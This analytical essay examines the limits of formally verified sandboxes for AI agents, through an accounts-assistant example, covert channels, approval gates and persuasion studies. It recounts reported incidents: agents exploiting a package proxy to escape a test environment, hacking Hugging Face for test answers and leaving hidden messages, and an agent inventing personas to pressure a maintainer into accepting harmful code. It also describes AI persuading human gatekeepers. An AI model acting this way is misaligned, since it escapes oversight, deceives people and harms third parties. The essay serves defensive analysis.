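Suppose the firm gives the assistant a fourth action, run(c), where c is any command the computer can carry out. When the assistant runs a command, the sandbox records the event ran(c). The paying rule applies only to payment events, so this step satisfies it whatever the command does, and Dafny still accepts the proof. But the command might connect to the bank and send £50,000 to a stranger. The sandbox would record no "paid" event, so the theorem would not cover the transfer.

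The engineer could try to write a rule about c, but no program can work out, for every possible command, whether it will ever contact the bank. A rule that allowed only ten particular commands would work, but the assistant could then run only those ten. The remaining option is to run the commands inside a second sandbox with no network connection, but then the £1,000 limit depends on that sandbox and the proof adds very little.

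Effect exclusivity can also fail in less obvious ways. If the program that opens invoices also loads images from the web automatically, the action read(f) contacts an outside server. This breaks the contact rule, which allows messages only to the clerk, but the sandbox would report no violation because its model of read(f) includes no contact with anyone. Moon and Varshney warn about direct calls from Python code and about any network access that the agent's program has by default.

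### Leaks through timing

Some effects are hard to include in any model because nobody intended them to carry information. A side channel lets an observer learn a secret from an effect such as the time a computation takes, without help from the program that holds the secret. In a covert channel, the program sends the secret on purpose, for example through the changes in speed that worried Lampson.

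seL4's confidentiality proof covers information that one program could leave for another in the kernel's own storage, but not timing. Clearing the processor's caches when the kernel switches between programs reduces such leaks, but some processors have no instruction for clearing all the relevant state, so software cannot close every channel. The version of the proof that NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre behind it, presented also required engineers to switch off direct memory access by devices and the signals that devices use to interrupt the processor.

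Engineers measure a covert channel by its capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably. Suppose the sender makes r signals a second, each meaning 0 or 1, and the receiver misreads each one with probability p, independently of the others. The capacity in bits per second is:

C = r × (1 − H(p)), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H(p) is the information lost to errors in each signal. It is 0 if the receiver never makes a mistake and 1 if the receiver is guessing.

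Suppose the assistant's program shares a processor with another program and can keep the processor busy or idle in each hundredth of a second. The other program misreads 11% of these signals. Each signal therefore carries 1 − H(0.11), or about 0.5 bits, and the capacity is 100 × 0.5 = 50 bits per second. A 128-bit encryption key would leak in under three seconds, but a one-terabyte file would take about 5,000 years, so whether a slow channel matters depends on the size of the secret.

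Timing leaks threaten secrecy but not the £1,000 limit, because reading a signal does not let anyone make a payment. The firm might believe that its bank balance can reach only the clerk, while a second program on the same machine infers it from the assistant's timing and sends it elsewhere. The assistant would need such an accomplice, as Lampson's program did, and enough control over its own timing, which is much easier to get with run(c) than with three fixed actions.

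### The escape of July 2026

OpenAI's agents left a test environment in July 2026, and the weak point was a supporting program the environment relied on. OpenAI (2026) published a first statement on 21 July and a full technical report in August. At the time of the incident, the company was measuring how well its models could attack software, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

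The environment had no direct internet access. Agents could install software packages only through a proxy, another company's program that OpenAI ran internally to fetch and store the packages. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in the proxy and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. In September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still described this as the most severe case of its kind that the company had found.

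A proof like Moon and Varshney's would not have prevented the escape. According to OpenAI's technical report, the environment gave agents a command line and Python, so the permitted actions included something very close to run(c), and all the protection had to come from the layers below.

A proof about the proxy would have been more useful. To prove that the proxy contacted only approved package servers, whatever request it received, engineers would have had to remove the flaw that agents used to reach the internet. But the proxy was a large program with many functions, and a proof would have had to cover all of them. Agents had already exploited different flaws in it in May and June. OpenAI blocked the vulnerable parts on 5 and 6 July and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day. A much smaller program that only fetched files from a fixed list would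 have been easier to verify, and probably safer even without a proof.

Even with a verified proxy, other routes to the internet might have remained. On 9 July two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted their sandbox. One tried to reach the internet from there, and OpenAI's network controls blocked it until it went through the proxy. If the proxy had been verified, whether that agent reached the internet would have depended on those controls.

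The agents also used access that OpenAI had given them to leave messages for one another in the proxy's storage, without exploiting a flaw. A rule about which servers the proxy may contact would have allowed these messages. Ruling them out would have required a proof of noninterference between one agent's test and the next. Alhindi concludes that the agents were limited and that the limit failed.

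### Does engineering effort close the gap?

Moon and Varshney regard the gap between the formal description and the running system as an engineering problem that does not grow with the AI's ability. There is good evidence that engineering effort can narrow this gap. Engineers have removed the compiler from seL4's list of assumptions, and they produced a verified checker for Lean within months. seL4's developers think every software assumption on their list could in theory be proved, although combining the proofs is still difficult. Some assumption about the physical world will always remain, because a cosmic ray can change a computer's memory even if all the software has been proved correct.

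The evidence on the other side comes from stronger models attacking layers that have no proof. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, quotes results from ExploitGym, the benchmark that OpenAI was running. In each task, a model receives a reported flaw in real software and must produce a working attack. Of 898 tasks, the two best models completed 157 and 120, the next completed 54, and every other model completed fewer than 15. The benchmark measures the ability to exploit known flaws, but the July agents also found new ones. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, argues that benchmarks and expert assessments had already given reason to expect this.

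A small calculation shows how both claims can be true. Suppose the unverified layers contain ten flaws, any one of which would let an agent out. If an agent has a 1% chance of finding each flaw, independently of the others, its chance of escaping is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. If a stronger agent has a 20% chance of finding each, its chance of escaping through the same ten flaws is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Even if engineers remove eight of the flaws, the stronger agent escapes 36% of the time, more often than the weaker agent did with all ten in place. Only a layer with no flaws is equally safe against both agents, and proof is the best known way to get one.

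Defenders can use strong models too. OpenAI now uses its own models to search its research systems for weaknesses, and has put high-risk work behind two independent layers of network isolation. Defenders have the source code and can start early, but they have to find every flaw that matters, while an agent needs only one. A laboratory testing its most capable model also has no stronger model to check the sandbox with beforehand.

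The proof's assumptions also have to stay true after the proof is finished. "It is not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once," OpenAI's report says, because people keep changing the systems around them. If someone in the accounts office installs a new invoice reader that loads images from the web, effect exclusivity stops being true even though the old proof is still valid.

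So the engineering effort a firm needs depends on how capable its agent is, except where a proof has removed the flaws. It also depends on how much unverified code the agent can reach. OpenAI's agents could run their own programs against the proxy and the operating system. The accounts assistant can only read invoices, request payments and write to the clerk, so it can't reach most flaws in the machine underneath. But it doesn't need a flaw in any of these layers to get past the £1,000 limit with the clerk's help.

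## Why does a message to a person fall outside the proof?

Suppose the accounts assistant sends the clerk this message: "Brown Ltd, our new paper supplier, is waiting for £900. Please add it to the list today." Brown Ltd does not exist. The sandbox checks the message against its three rules. Sending it reads no file and moves no money, so the reading and paying rules hold. The recipient is the clerk, so the contact rule holds too, and the sandbox delivers the message.

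It would have delivered an honest report or a page of random letters just the same. Let told(clerk, t) be the event in which the text t reaches the clerk. For any state s and any two texts t₁ and t₂:

Π(s, send(clerk, t₁), told(clerk, t₁), s) = Π(s, send(clerk, t₂), told(clerk, t₂), s)

Both sides are always true, so a proof of Π tells the firm nothing about what the clerk will read.

The proof also covers the case where the clerk adds a supplier between two requests, whatever her reasons. If she adds Brown Ltd, the assistant can then request pay(Brown Ltd, 900). The sandbox finds the name on the list and sends £900 to whoever controls the account, and every step satisfies the policy.

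### Which rules about a text can a program check?

Some rules about a text are boundary properties, such as a rule that a message has at most 200 characters, contains no digits, or matches one of ten approved sentences. A program can check each of these rules, and Moon and Varshney's method could prove that a sandbox enforces them. A content property is a rule about what a text means or does to its reader, such as "this message does not deceive the clerk".

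Whether a message deceives someone depends on facts outside its text. "Smith Ltd has moved its account to another bank" is true only if the firm has done so, and the sandbox has no record of whether it has. An accurate sentence can also mislead. "We paid Brown Ltd's last invoice without any trouble" may leave out that the firm disputed the three before it, and whether the clerk ends up with a false belief depends on what she already knew. None of the four arguments of Π contains these facts.

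An engineer could add a second AI model as a judge and let the sandbox deliver only the messages that the judge marks as honest. "The judge marked this message as honest" is a boundary property, and Dafny could check a proof of it. But the proof would show only that the judge had marked the message as honest, and the judge could be wrong.

Moon and Varshney leave content properties out of their guarantee "by design". Their theorem can treat the AI as a source of arbitrary requests because no rule depends on interpreting what the AI writes. For content, they recommend other methods, such as statistical limits on how often a model gives harmful replies. These limits hold only for the assumed kinds of prompt. They leave to future work a theorem combining the two kinds of guarantee.

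They also argue that the most serious agent failures, including irreversible payments, are boundary failures, because the agent has to cross a boundary to cause them. This is true of payments the assistant makes. But the clerk has her own connection to the bank, and the verified software does not check how she uses it.

Of the failures that Moon and Varshney's proof leaves open, a persuaded clerk is the most like a gap in the policy. A policy writer can usually fix a gap by adding the missing rule, but here that rule is a content property, so the writer could only restrict what the assistant may send.

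### Permission and authority

Computer security uses the terms "permission" and "authority" to distinguish what the assistant may do from what it can bring about. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro define a program's permissions as the actions it may take on things it can access directly. Its authority also includes the effects it can cause through permitted interactions with others. In their example, Alice may read a password file and Bob may not, but Alice sends Bob copies of the text. Bob then has authority to read the file, but not permission. His authority depends both on the system's permissions, which let Alice read the file and talk to Bob, and on how Alice behaves.

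Alan Karp gives another example in *Permity* (Nicol, 2026), a discussion on a mailing list for capability specialists. Only the administrator and the web server have permission to read the file that holds a website's home page. But the server shows the contents to anyone who asks for the page, so every visitor has authority to see them. Someone who looked only at permissions might miss this and think the file was a safe place for secrets. Karp adds that your authority changes when the thing you call changes its behaviour, even if your permissions stay the same.

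The assistant's authority can change in this way too. At first the clerk phones every new supplier before adding it to the list. After six months of good advice from the assistant, she stops phoning. The assistant's authority has grown, even though nobody has changed the software or the assistant's permissions and Dafny would still accept the same proof.

The clerk can also change the assistant's permissions by acting on its advice. Once she has added Brown Ltd to the list, the assistant is allowed to pay it repeatedly without asking her.

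### What can the assistant reach?

A small graph shows how much depends on the clerk. It has four nodes, which are the assistant, the clerk, the supplier list and the bank. An arrow from x to y means that x can change what happens at y. Four arrows follow from the way the firm set up its accounts:

- assistant → bank, because the assistant can pay listed suppliers up to £1,000;
- clerk → list, because she can add suppliers;
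- clerk → bank, because she can approve larger payments;
- list → bank, because the list determines which payments the sandbox will send.

The fifth arrow, assistant → clerk, means that the clerk acts on the assistant's advice. Delivering messages to her doesn't by itself create this arrow, since she might ignore them all.

We find what the assistant can reach by starting with a set that contains only the assistant, adding every node that an arrow leads to from the set, and repeating until there are no new nodes to add.

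| Round | Without the fifth arrow | With the fifth arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Start | assistant | assistant |
| 1 | assistant, bank | assistant, bank, clerk |
| 2 | nothing new | assistant, bank, clerk, list |
| 3 | | nothing new |

The bank is in both columns. Without the fifth arrow, the assistant can only bring about payments of up to £1,000 to suppliers on the firm's approved list of 50. The fifth arrow adds payments to anyone the clerk would add to that list, and payments of any size she would approve.

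Write P(x) for the effects that x has permission to cause, and D for the things the clerk would do after reading some message:

D = {e ∈ P(clerk) : there is a text t that would lead the clerk to do e}

The assistant's authority includes the actions it can take itself, P(assistant), and the actions its messages could get the clerk to take, D. It also includes any payments that the clerk's additions to the list make possible. The proof limits P(assistant) but not D. D can range from nothing, if the clerk ignores every message, to all of P(clerk), if for each thing she is able to do, some message would get her to do it.

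Miller and Shapiro explain that the arrangement of permissions alone can give only a reliable "no", when no path connects two nodes, or a "maybe". In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) use this to confine programs by checking that no connection joins them to the rest of the system. The firm could do the same by removing the send action, but then the assistant could not ask about a doubtful invoice.

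If a path exists, the answer is "maybe", and a better answer requires knowing how the nodes along it behave. In the discussion Nicol started, Mark Miller, an author of both papers, therefore warns specialists not to equate authority with reachability.

The sandbox's payment program has access to the firm's whole account and takes requests from the assistant. Judging by those connections alone, the assistant might be able to empty the account. The proof rules this out using the program's code, which refuses forbidden requests. The clerk also sits between the assistant and the bank, but she has no code that could be used to prove what she will refuse.

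Miller and Shapiro's model doesn't include the clerk. It divides the world into a computer system and everything outside, with devices on the boundary that connect to the outside "by unexplained means". The assistant's message leaves the system through the clerk's screen, and a new supplier's name enters through her keyboard. The mathematics doesn't connect the message to the name unless somebody adds a model of the clerk.

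### Is the clerk a confused deputy?

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the best-known example of misused authority in computer security. At Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, a compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

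Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and its own special permission, with no way to specify which one to use. Miller and colleagues call authority "ambient" when a program uses it without selecting it. They point out that the compiler was supposed to have access to the billing file, but it used that access for the wrong purpose.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives a formal definition with four conditions, and the persuaded clerk appears to meet them all:

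1. The user lacks a privilege. (The assistant may not add suppliers.)
2. The deputy has it. (The clerk may.)
3. The user sends the deputy a request. (The assistant asks her to add Brown Ltd.)
4. As a consequence, the deputy uses the privilege. (She adds it.)

But suppose Brown Ltd is a real company, and the clerk checks its details before adding it. She still meets the same four conditions, even though she has done her job properly, so the definition is too broad for someone whose job is to act on other people's reports. Miller and colleagues define a confused deputy more narrowly, as one manipulated into using its authority "inappropriately". This excludes the careful clerk, but applying it requires knowing whether the supplier was real, which the sandbox cannot determine.

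Hardy's remedy doesn't carry over to the clerk either. He proposed that users hand the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability to hand over. If the clerk followed this principle, she would accept a request to add a supplier only from someone who already had the right to add one. The assistant has no such right, so she would have to refuse all its requests, including the useful ones. Hardy's compiler should never have used its own permission for the user's file, whereas the firm employs the clerk to use hers. She also knows whose authority she is using, but is mistaken about whether Brown Ltd exists.

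In the mailing-list discussion, Miller treats the confused deputy as one of many "excess authority" bugs, in which someone ends up with more authority than the designers intended. That description seems to fit this case better, because the assistant can choose suppliers through the clerk, which the firm never intended.

Writers on AI agents usually treat the agent as the deputy. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarise invoices, and hidden text in one message requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent, and the payment goes out with valid credentials. The payment service can identify the caller but cannot detect that an outsider's text caused the call. In the accounts office, the outsider's text could steer the assistant, whose own text could then steer the clerk. Software such as LLMbda can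 prevent the first step but not the second, which could happen even without an outsider because the assistant might invent Brown Ltd by mistake.

### What happens when a person approves?

Endorsement is the step at which a system starts to treat untrusted data as trusted. It can be automatic, as in LLMbda, but often a person does it by approving a request. An approval is meant to let some untrusted data affect trusted actions, which strict noninterference would forbid. Proofs about systems with approvals therefore take the person's decisions as given and show that untrusted data cannot affect trusted actions in any other way.

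*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a system that protects an agent's long-term memory. Suppose the accounts assistant used it, and an email arrived giving a new account number for Smith Ltd. The AI model that plans the work would receive only a handle, a reference to the email that it could pass on but not read. A second model, which has no tools, would search the untrusted text. Before the number could go into a payment, a gate would show the clerk the exact number, its source and the tool that would use it, and she would accept or reject it.

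They prove two theorems, and Lean has checked the proofs for a system with one user. The first, Action Integrity, states that every value that reaches a sensitive tool is either one that the user typed or one that she accepted, character for character, for that tool. The second, Reasoning Integrity, compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, whose untrusted data may differ in any way. DT(ρ) is the record of everything the user saw and decided during a run, and Beh(ρ) is what the planning model did. If the user's typing, the random choices and the timetable of events are the same in both runs, then:

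DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⇒ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂)

An attacker can therefore change what the planning model does only by changing something the user sees or decides. This is a strong result against hidden instructions, because every successful attack leaves a trace in a log. But if a false account number appears on the clerk's screen and she accepts it, the two records differ and the theorem no longer limits what happens next.

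Action Integrity assumes that the user accepts a value only if she intends to authorise exactly that value for that tool. This rules out a clerk who clicks "accept" without reading, but not one who has been deceived. If she believes a fraudster's account number belongs to Smith Ltd, she intends to authorise that number, so the theorem holds even though the money goes to the fraudster. Jiang and colleagues use "trust" to mean that data has the right origin or approval, and they describe their result as "not a proof that the user cannot be manipulated".

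The clerk can also let the number in without using the gate. PerMIT treats pasted text as untrusted but typed text as trusted, so if she reads the account number on her screen and types it herself, PerMIT treats it as her own trusted input. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that what people see can affect what they type, and they rely on the log to record what was on the screen.

Each approval also covers more than the action she is reviewing. Once she has accepted a value for a tool, the agent may reuse it with that tool for another purpose and combine it with other approved values. If she accepts Brown Ltd's account number for a £40 payment and the amount £900 for an electricity bill, the agent may send £900 to Brown Ltd.

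PerMIT did well in tests that planted malicious text in an agent's memory. When an AI model made the decisions at the gate, no attack succeeded. When the gate accepted everything, at most 10% of attacks succeeded, so the design gives some protection without judgement at the gate. But no person made these decisions in the tests, so they provide no evidence about how easily people are deceived.

A larger version of PerMIT pools approvals from many users, and its mathematics does include human error. Suppose each honest reviewer has at least a probability q of catching a false entry, however many others have missed it. The chance that g reviewers all miss it is then at most (1 − q)^g. With ten reviewers and q = 0.5, this limit is about 0.1%. If the entry is so plausible that each reviewer has only a 5% chance of catching it, the limit rises to about 60%. Jiang and colleagues assume a value for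 q, and nobody can use logs of past decisions to establish it for every kind of lie.

Approval by a person is already a common safeguard. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents. None of the 21 systems came with a proof that its software enforces its policies correctly, and four of the five agents relied at least partly on frequent requests for approval. Michael and Roesner cite evidence that people grant too much when these requests overwhelm them. Odersky and colleagues also warn that people tire of confirmation requests and tend to ignore them. A real clerk may therefore fail either by not reading a request or by believing it.

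### Isn't the clerk at fault?

One might object that the clerk chose to add Brown Ltd. The firm gave her that power, the sandbox enforced all its rules, and nobody forced her. On this view, the loss is her responsibility and the proof held as intended.

This is largely right as a defence of the people who built the sandbox, since Moon and Varshney say explicitly that their guarantee does not cover manipulation. But whether anyone is to blame for a loss is a separate question from whether the guarantee rules that loss out.

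One clerk might add Brown Ltd. without reading the message properly. Another might look up the company, phone the number on its invoice and speak to an accomplice who confirms everything. Most people would blame the first clerk more, but the firm loses the same £900 in both cases, and what the proof guarantees doesn't depend on who was at fault.

Hardy made a similar distinction when he asked "Who is to blame?" and then asked what could be changed. He concluded that the code that wrote the debugging output was not to blame, because it was correct when written and became wrong when the company gave the compiler a new permission. The clerk's power to add suppliers may have been reasonable while only colleagues wrote to her. It became riskier when the firm connected an AI agent to her inbox, although her permissions had not changed.

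*Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of AI agents, describes the same kind of failure. A person "rubber-stamps an action the agent has framed as urgent", and the result may be within the system's permissions but contrary to what the organisation wanted. For the accounts office, the difference comes down to two statements:

- Whatever the clerk does, the assistant itself pays only suppliers on the list, and at most £1,000 a payment.
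- The firm never pays a fraudster because of something the assistant wrote.

The proof establishes the first statement if its assumptions about the machine hold. A manager who hears that the assistant's payments are "verified" might reasonably think it establishes the second.

The objection also treats the clerk's choice as independent of the assistant, although the assistant wrote the message that led to it. The proof covers every possible payment request, so by the same standard the firm should consider every message the assistant could send, including the one most likely to persuade this clerk. If even one of those messages would lead her to approve £50,000, that payment is within the assistant's authority.

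D already accounts for every possible text, so a more capable agent adds nothing to it, but that agent is more likely to find a text that persuades the clerk. The clerk's judgement may therefore protect the firm less as agents improve, and only experiments with people can show how much less.

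## How often do AI systems talk people into harmful decisions?

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, began playing a game that resembles Vinge's scene of a captive machine and its keeper. People had told him that an AI would be harmless if it could only exchange text with its makers, because nothing it wrote could make them release it. He offered to play the AI in a private text chat with them. The other player, the gatekeeper, could refuse to release the AI for any reason, but had to keep talking for at least two hours. A gatekeeper who didn't release it would receive $10.

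Playing the AI, Yudkowsky persuaded Nathan Russell to release him in March 2002, and David McFadzean, who stood to gain $20, in July. The second game took about four hours, according to an email he sent that month. He then wrote down rules. The AI player could not offer real money or trick the gatekeeper into typing the words of release, and won only if the gatekeeper decided to let the AI out. After people offered him stakes of thousands of dollars, he played three more games. In his essay *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he reports that he won the first and lost the other two, which made three wins in five.

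These games are weak evidence of how often people give in. Both players promised to reveal nothing except the result. Yudkowsky explained in another email that sceptics would otherwise read the transcript and decide it wouldn't have convinced them. But the secrecy also prevents anyone from checking what persuaded the gatekeepers, or whether it would work for a real AI.

The players were also unusual, because Yudkowsky's policy was to play only people who wanted to confine a superhuman AI in this way and couldn't imagine it persuading them. He describes the last three, however, as merely curious. Even if he had picked his opponents at random, three wins in five would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Tuxedage, another player, reports two more wins in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, but players choose which games to publish. Yudkowsky calls his own results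 "strictly anecdotal evidence".

The games are better evidence for a narrower claim, that people can misjudge how persuadable they are. The first two gatekeepers doubted that any message could make them open the box, and then both opened it. So a firm can't safely rely on the clerk's own opinion of what a message could get her to do.

### Hidden goals in four ordinary decisions

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) recruited 120 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each participant talked to an AI and made a decision in each of four scenarios. In two of them, the AI had a hidden goal and tried to steer the participant towards a worse choice. In the other two, it gave honest help so that participants wouldn't assume every AI was against them.

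Some participants also had a "warden", a second AI model that read the conversation and could send them private warnings. The warden could not block or change anything the first AI wrote. Participants made the decision the first AI was steering them toward 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one.

The table shows how the AI's success rate changed in each scenario, in percentage points. The last column covers a separate test in which the AI received a profile of the participant.

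| Scenario | The AI's hidden goal | Change with a warden | Change with a profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | The participant picks the weaker of two candidates | −19 | −18.8 |
| File access | The participant gives a coding agent access to a whole home folder | −39 | −0.2 |
| Board pitch | The participant backs a risky plan over a safer one | −38 | +20.1 |
| Investment | The participant buys a fund that earns the broker a high fee | −45 | +3.7 |

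The file-access scenario is the closest to the accounts office. The participant was setting up a simple website with a coding agent, which asked for far more access than the job needed. The participant could grant access that the agent could not take for itself, just as the clerk can add a supplier.

The 65.4% figure counts every decision that matched the AI's hidden goal, including those participants would have made anyway. Hiring and the board pitch each offered two options, so someone guessing would have matched the goal half the time. The study had no group that decided without AI, so it can't show how often people choose badly by themselves. However, the warden lowered the figure by 35 points, so at least a third of the decisions must have depended on what participants read during the exercise and not on fixed preferences.

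The figure could also be higher with other models. The AI with the hidden goal was Gemini 3 Flash, a small, fast model from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

When the AI was honest, participants who received warnings from a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often than those without one. The drop was largest in the hiring and investment scenarios, where the warden sometimes flagged an ordinary discussion of pros and cons as an attempt to steer. In the file-access scenario, participants who turned down an honest request usually offered something narrower, such as access to a few files. The study's figures count that as a failure, but a security specialist might prefer the narrower offer.

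### Does it help an AI to know its target?

In half of the conversations with a hidden goal, Wachowiak and colleagues gave the AI the participant's scores on a personality questionnaire and answers about their experience with chatbots, programming and investing. Giving the AI this information made no significant difference in any scenario.

This result can't rule out a large effect. Each scenario had about 60 conversations with a hidden goal, roughly 30 with a profile and 30 without. With groups that small, chance alone can easily produce a difference of up to 25 points in either direction, so neither the rise of 20.1 points nor the fall of 18.8 shows that profiles had an effect. Wachowiak and colleagues say the study may have been too small. They also found no benefit from profiles in a much larger set of conversations, but AI models played the people in those.

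*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts one study, in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, with another that found only small effects. An assistant that has exchanged messages with the same clerk for a year would have much more information about her than a questionnaire reveals, including which requests she checks and which she approves without checking. None of these experiments tested persuasion based on that kind of information.

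The simulations included a version of Yudkowsky's game, in which an AI in a sandbox asks its operator for unrestricted internet access. Without a warden, the AI achieved its hidden goal 34.7% of the time across all 14 scenarios. But the models that played the targets gave in less often than people did and followed the warden's advice much more closely, so these results are little help in estimating how a real operator would respond.

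### Would a trained operator do better?

The participants were about 30 years old on average, and the study didn't select them for experience with the decisions they faced. The accounts clerk knows her job, can phone a new supplier or ask a colleague, and has to answer for her mistakes. All of this should make her harder to persuade than someone doing an online exercise.

On the other hand, the participants met each AI once, while paying attention to an unfamiliar task. The clerk hears from the same assistant every day, and it is usually right. The study shows that ordinary people often go along with bad advice from a plausible AI, but it can't show whether training outweighs the habit of trusting a familiar assistant.

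Programmers may approve an AI agent's requests out of habit, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports that users approve 97% of permission requests from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they read plans more closely than permission requests.

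Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research company for a coding study. It didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. At one point in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

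Most of these testers approved the command even though it appeared without an argument or a cover story. If the clerk has already approved 50 payments that day, she may approve another without any persuasion from the assistant.

Anthropic had a reason to want a low figure, since it was promoting an automatic check to replace these requests. The check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files were at risk.

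Evidence from real use is less dramatic, but not reassuring. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those where people had approved each action by hand, an AI model judged that 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for. The rate for all sessions must be lower, because the flagged ones were already suspicious.

About half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any program. Users with such broad rules had in effect given the agent the unlimited action run(c) without anyone having to deceive them.

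### AI against skilled human persuaders

Firms already survive dealing with persuasive people, such as salespeople and fraudsters. An AI agent adds a new danger if it is more persuasive than they are or can reach the clerk more easily. On average, early AI systems were no more persuasive than people, but more recent ones are more persuasive even than experts.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. The table shows how far ratings moved, compared with the ratings of participants who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

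| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

The best human canvassers, debaters and tournament players won prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the proposals themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. For the second experiment, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments reliably did better than the AI.

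The fourth experiment measured an action as well as an opinion. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers whose company had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

These experiments show how well AI models persuade, but giving a few pence to charity or changing one's mind about a policy is not a harmful decision. Only studies such as *LLM Wardens* show AI models leading people into bad choices. The reason for the AI's advantage still matters for the clerk. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the length and speed of a human typist, it did no better than the coached debaters.

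Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion in these experiments. Participants mostly couldn't tell when a claim was false, and those who heard more false claims were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had lied. These results don't fit the common assumption that an alert person can feel manipulation happening, whether it works by misleading them or by exploiting their biases.

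When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This decline is somewhat reassuring in politics, where people vote long after most conversations, but it wouldn't protect the accounts office. The clerk only needs to believe in Brown Ltd for the minute it takes to add it to the list, and it stays on the list even if the persuasion wears off.

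There are other reasons the results may not carry over to the office. The persuaders and participants were strangers, while the clerk knows her colleagues and may trust their advice over the assistant's. The participants had volunteered for long text conversations, but a busy clerk might stop reading after two lines.

It is also unclear how quickly models become more persuasive as their general capabilities improve. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* cites earlier experiments by Hackenburg's group in which the number of facts in a reply mattered more for persuasion than model size. Current models are clearly more persuasive than early systems, but these experiments don't show that each new generation is more persuasive than the last.

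### An agent that deceived people without instructions

In all these experiments, researchers told the AI to persuade someone, so the results measure how often people yield when an AI tries, not how often an AI would try without being told to. An accounts assistant that never tried to mislead the clerk would be safe in this respect, however persuasive it could be.

The clearest evidence that agents sometimes try to talk people into harmful decisions comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise that the institute ran 122 times in July 2026, with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet, some of them aimed at real people. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run.

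Mythos 5 therefore went beyond its task in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. These figures are not reliable as general rates because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to a single sustained effort, and some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project, which it had apparently connected to its task by mistake. The project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, had to approve the code first, so the agent invented people to press the maintainer to accept it.

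Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, spotted the harmful code and publicly warned the maintainer. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the agent then argued with him from two accounts. Demir didn't know that both belonged to an AI, and for a while he doubted his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was harmful, and the maintainer refused the change. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

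AISI never instructed the agent to deceive anyone. Its report describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task and the clearest case the institute had seen outside a simulation. The incident is therefore better evidence of what agents choose to do than any experiment in which researchers give the AI a hidden goal.

The conditions were unusually permissive, though. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the exercise look impossible to complete without breaking its limits, but agents also misbehaved in runs without the error. It is unclear when the agent understood that its targets were real. Willison (2026), commenting on AISI's technical report, called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" in those conditions.

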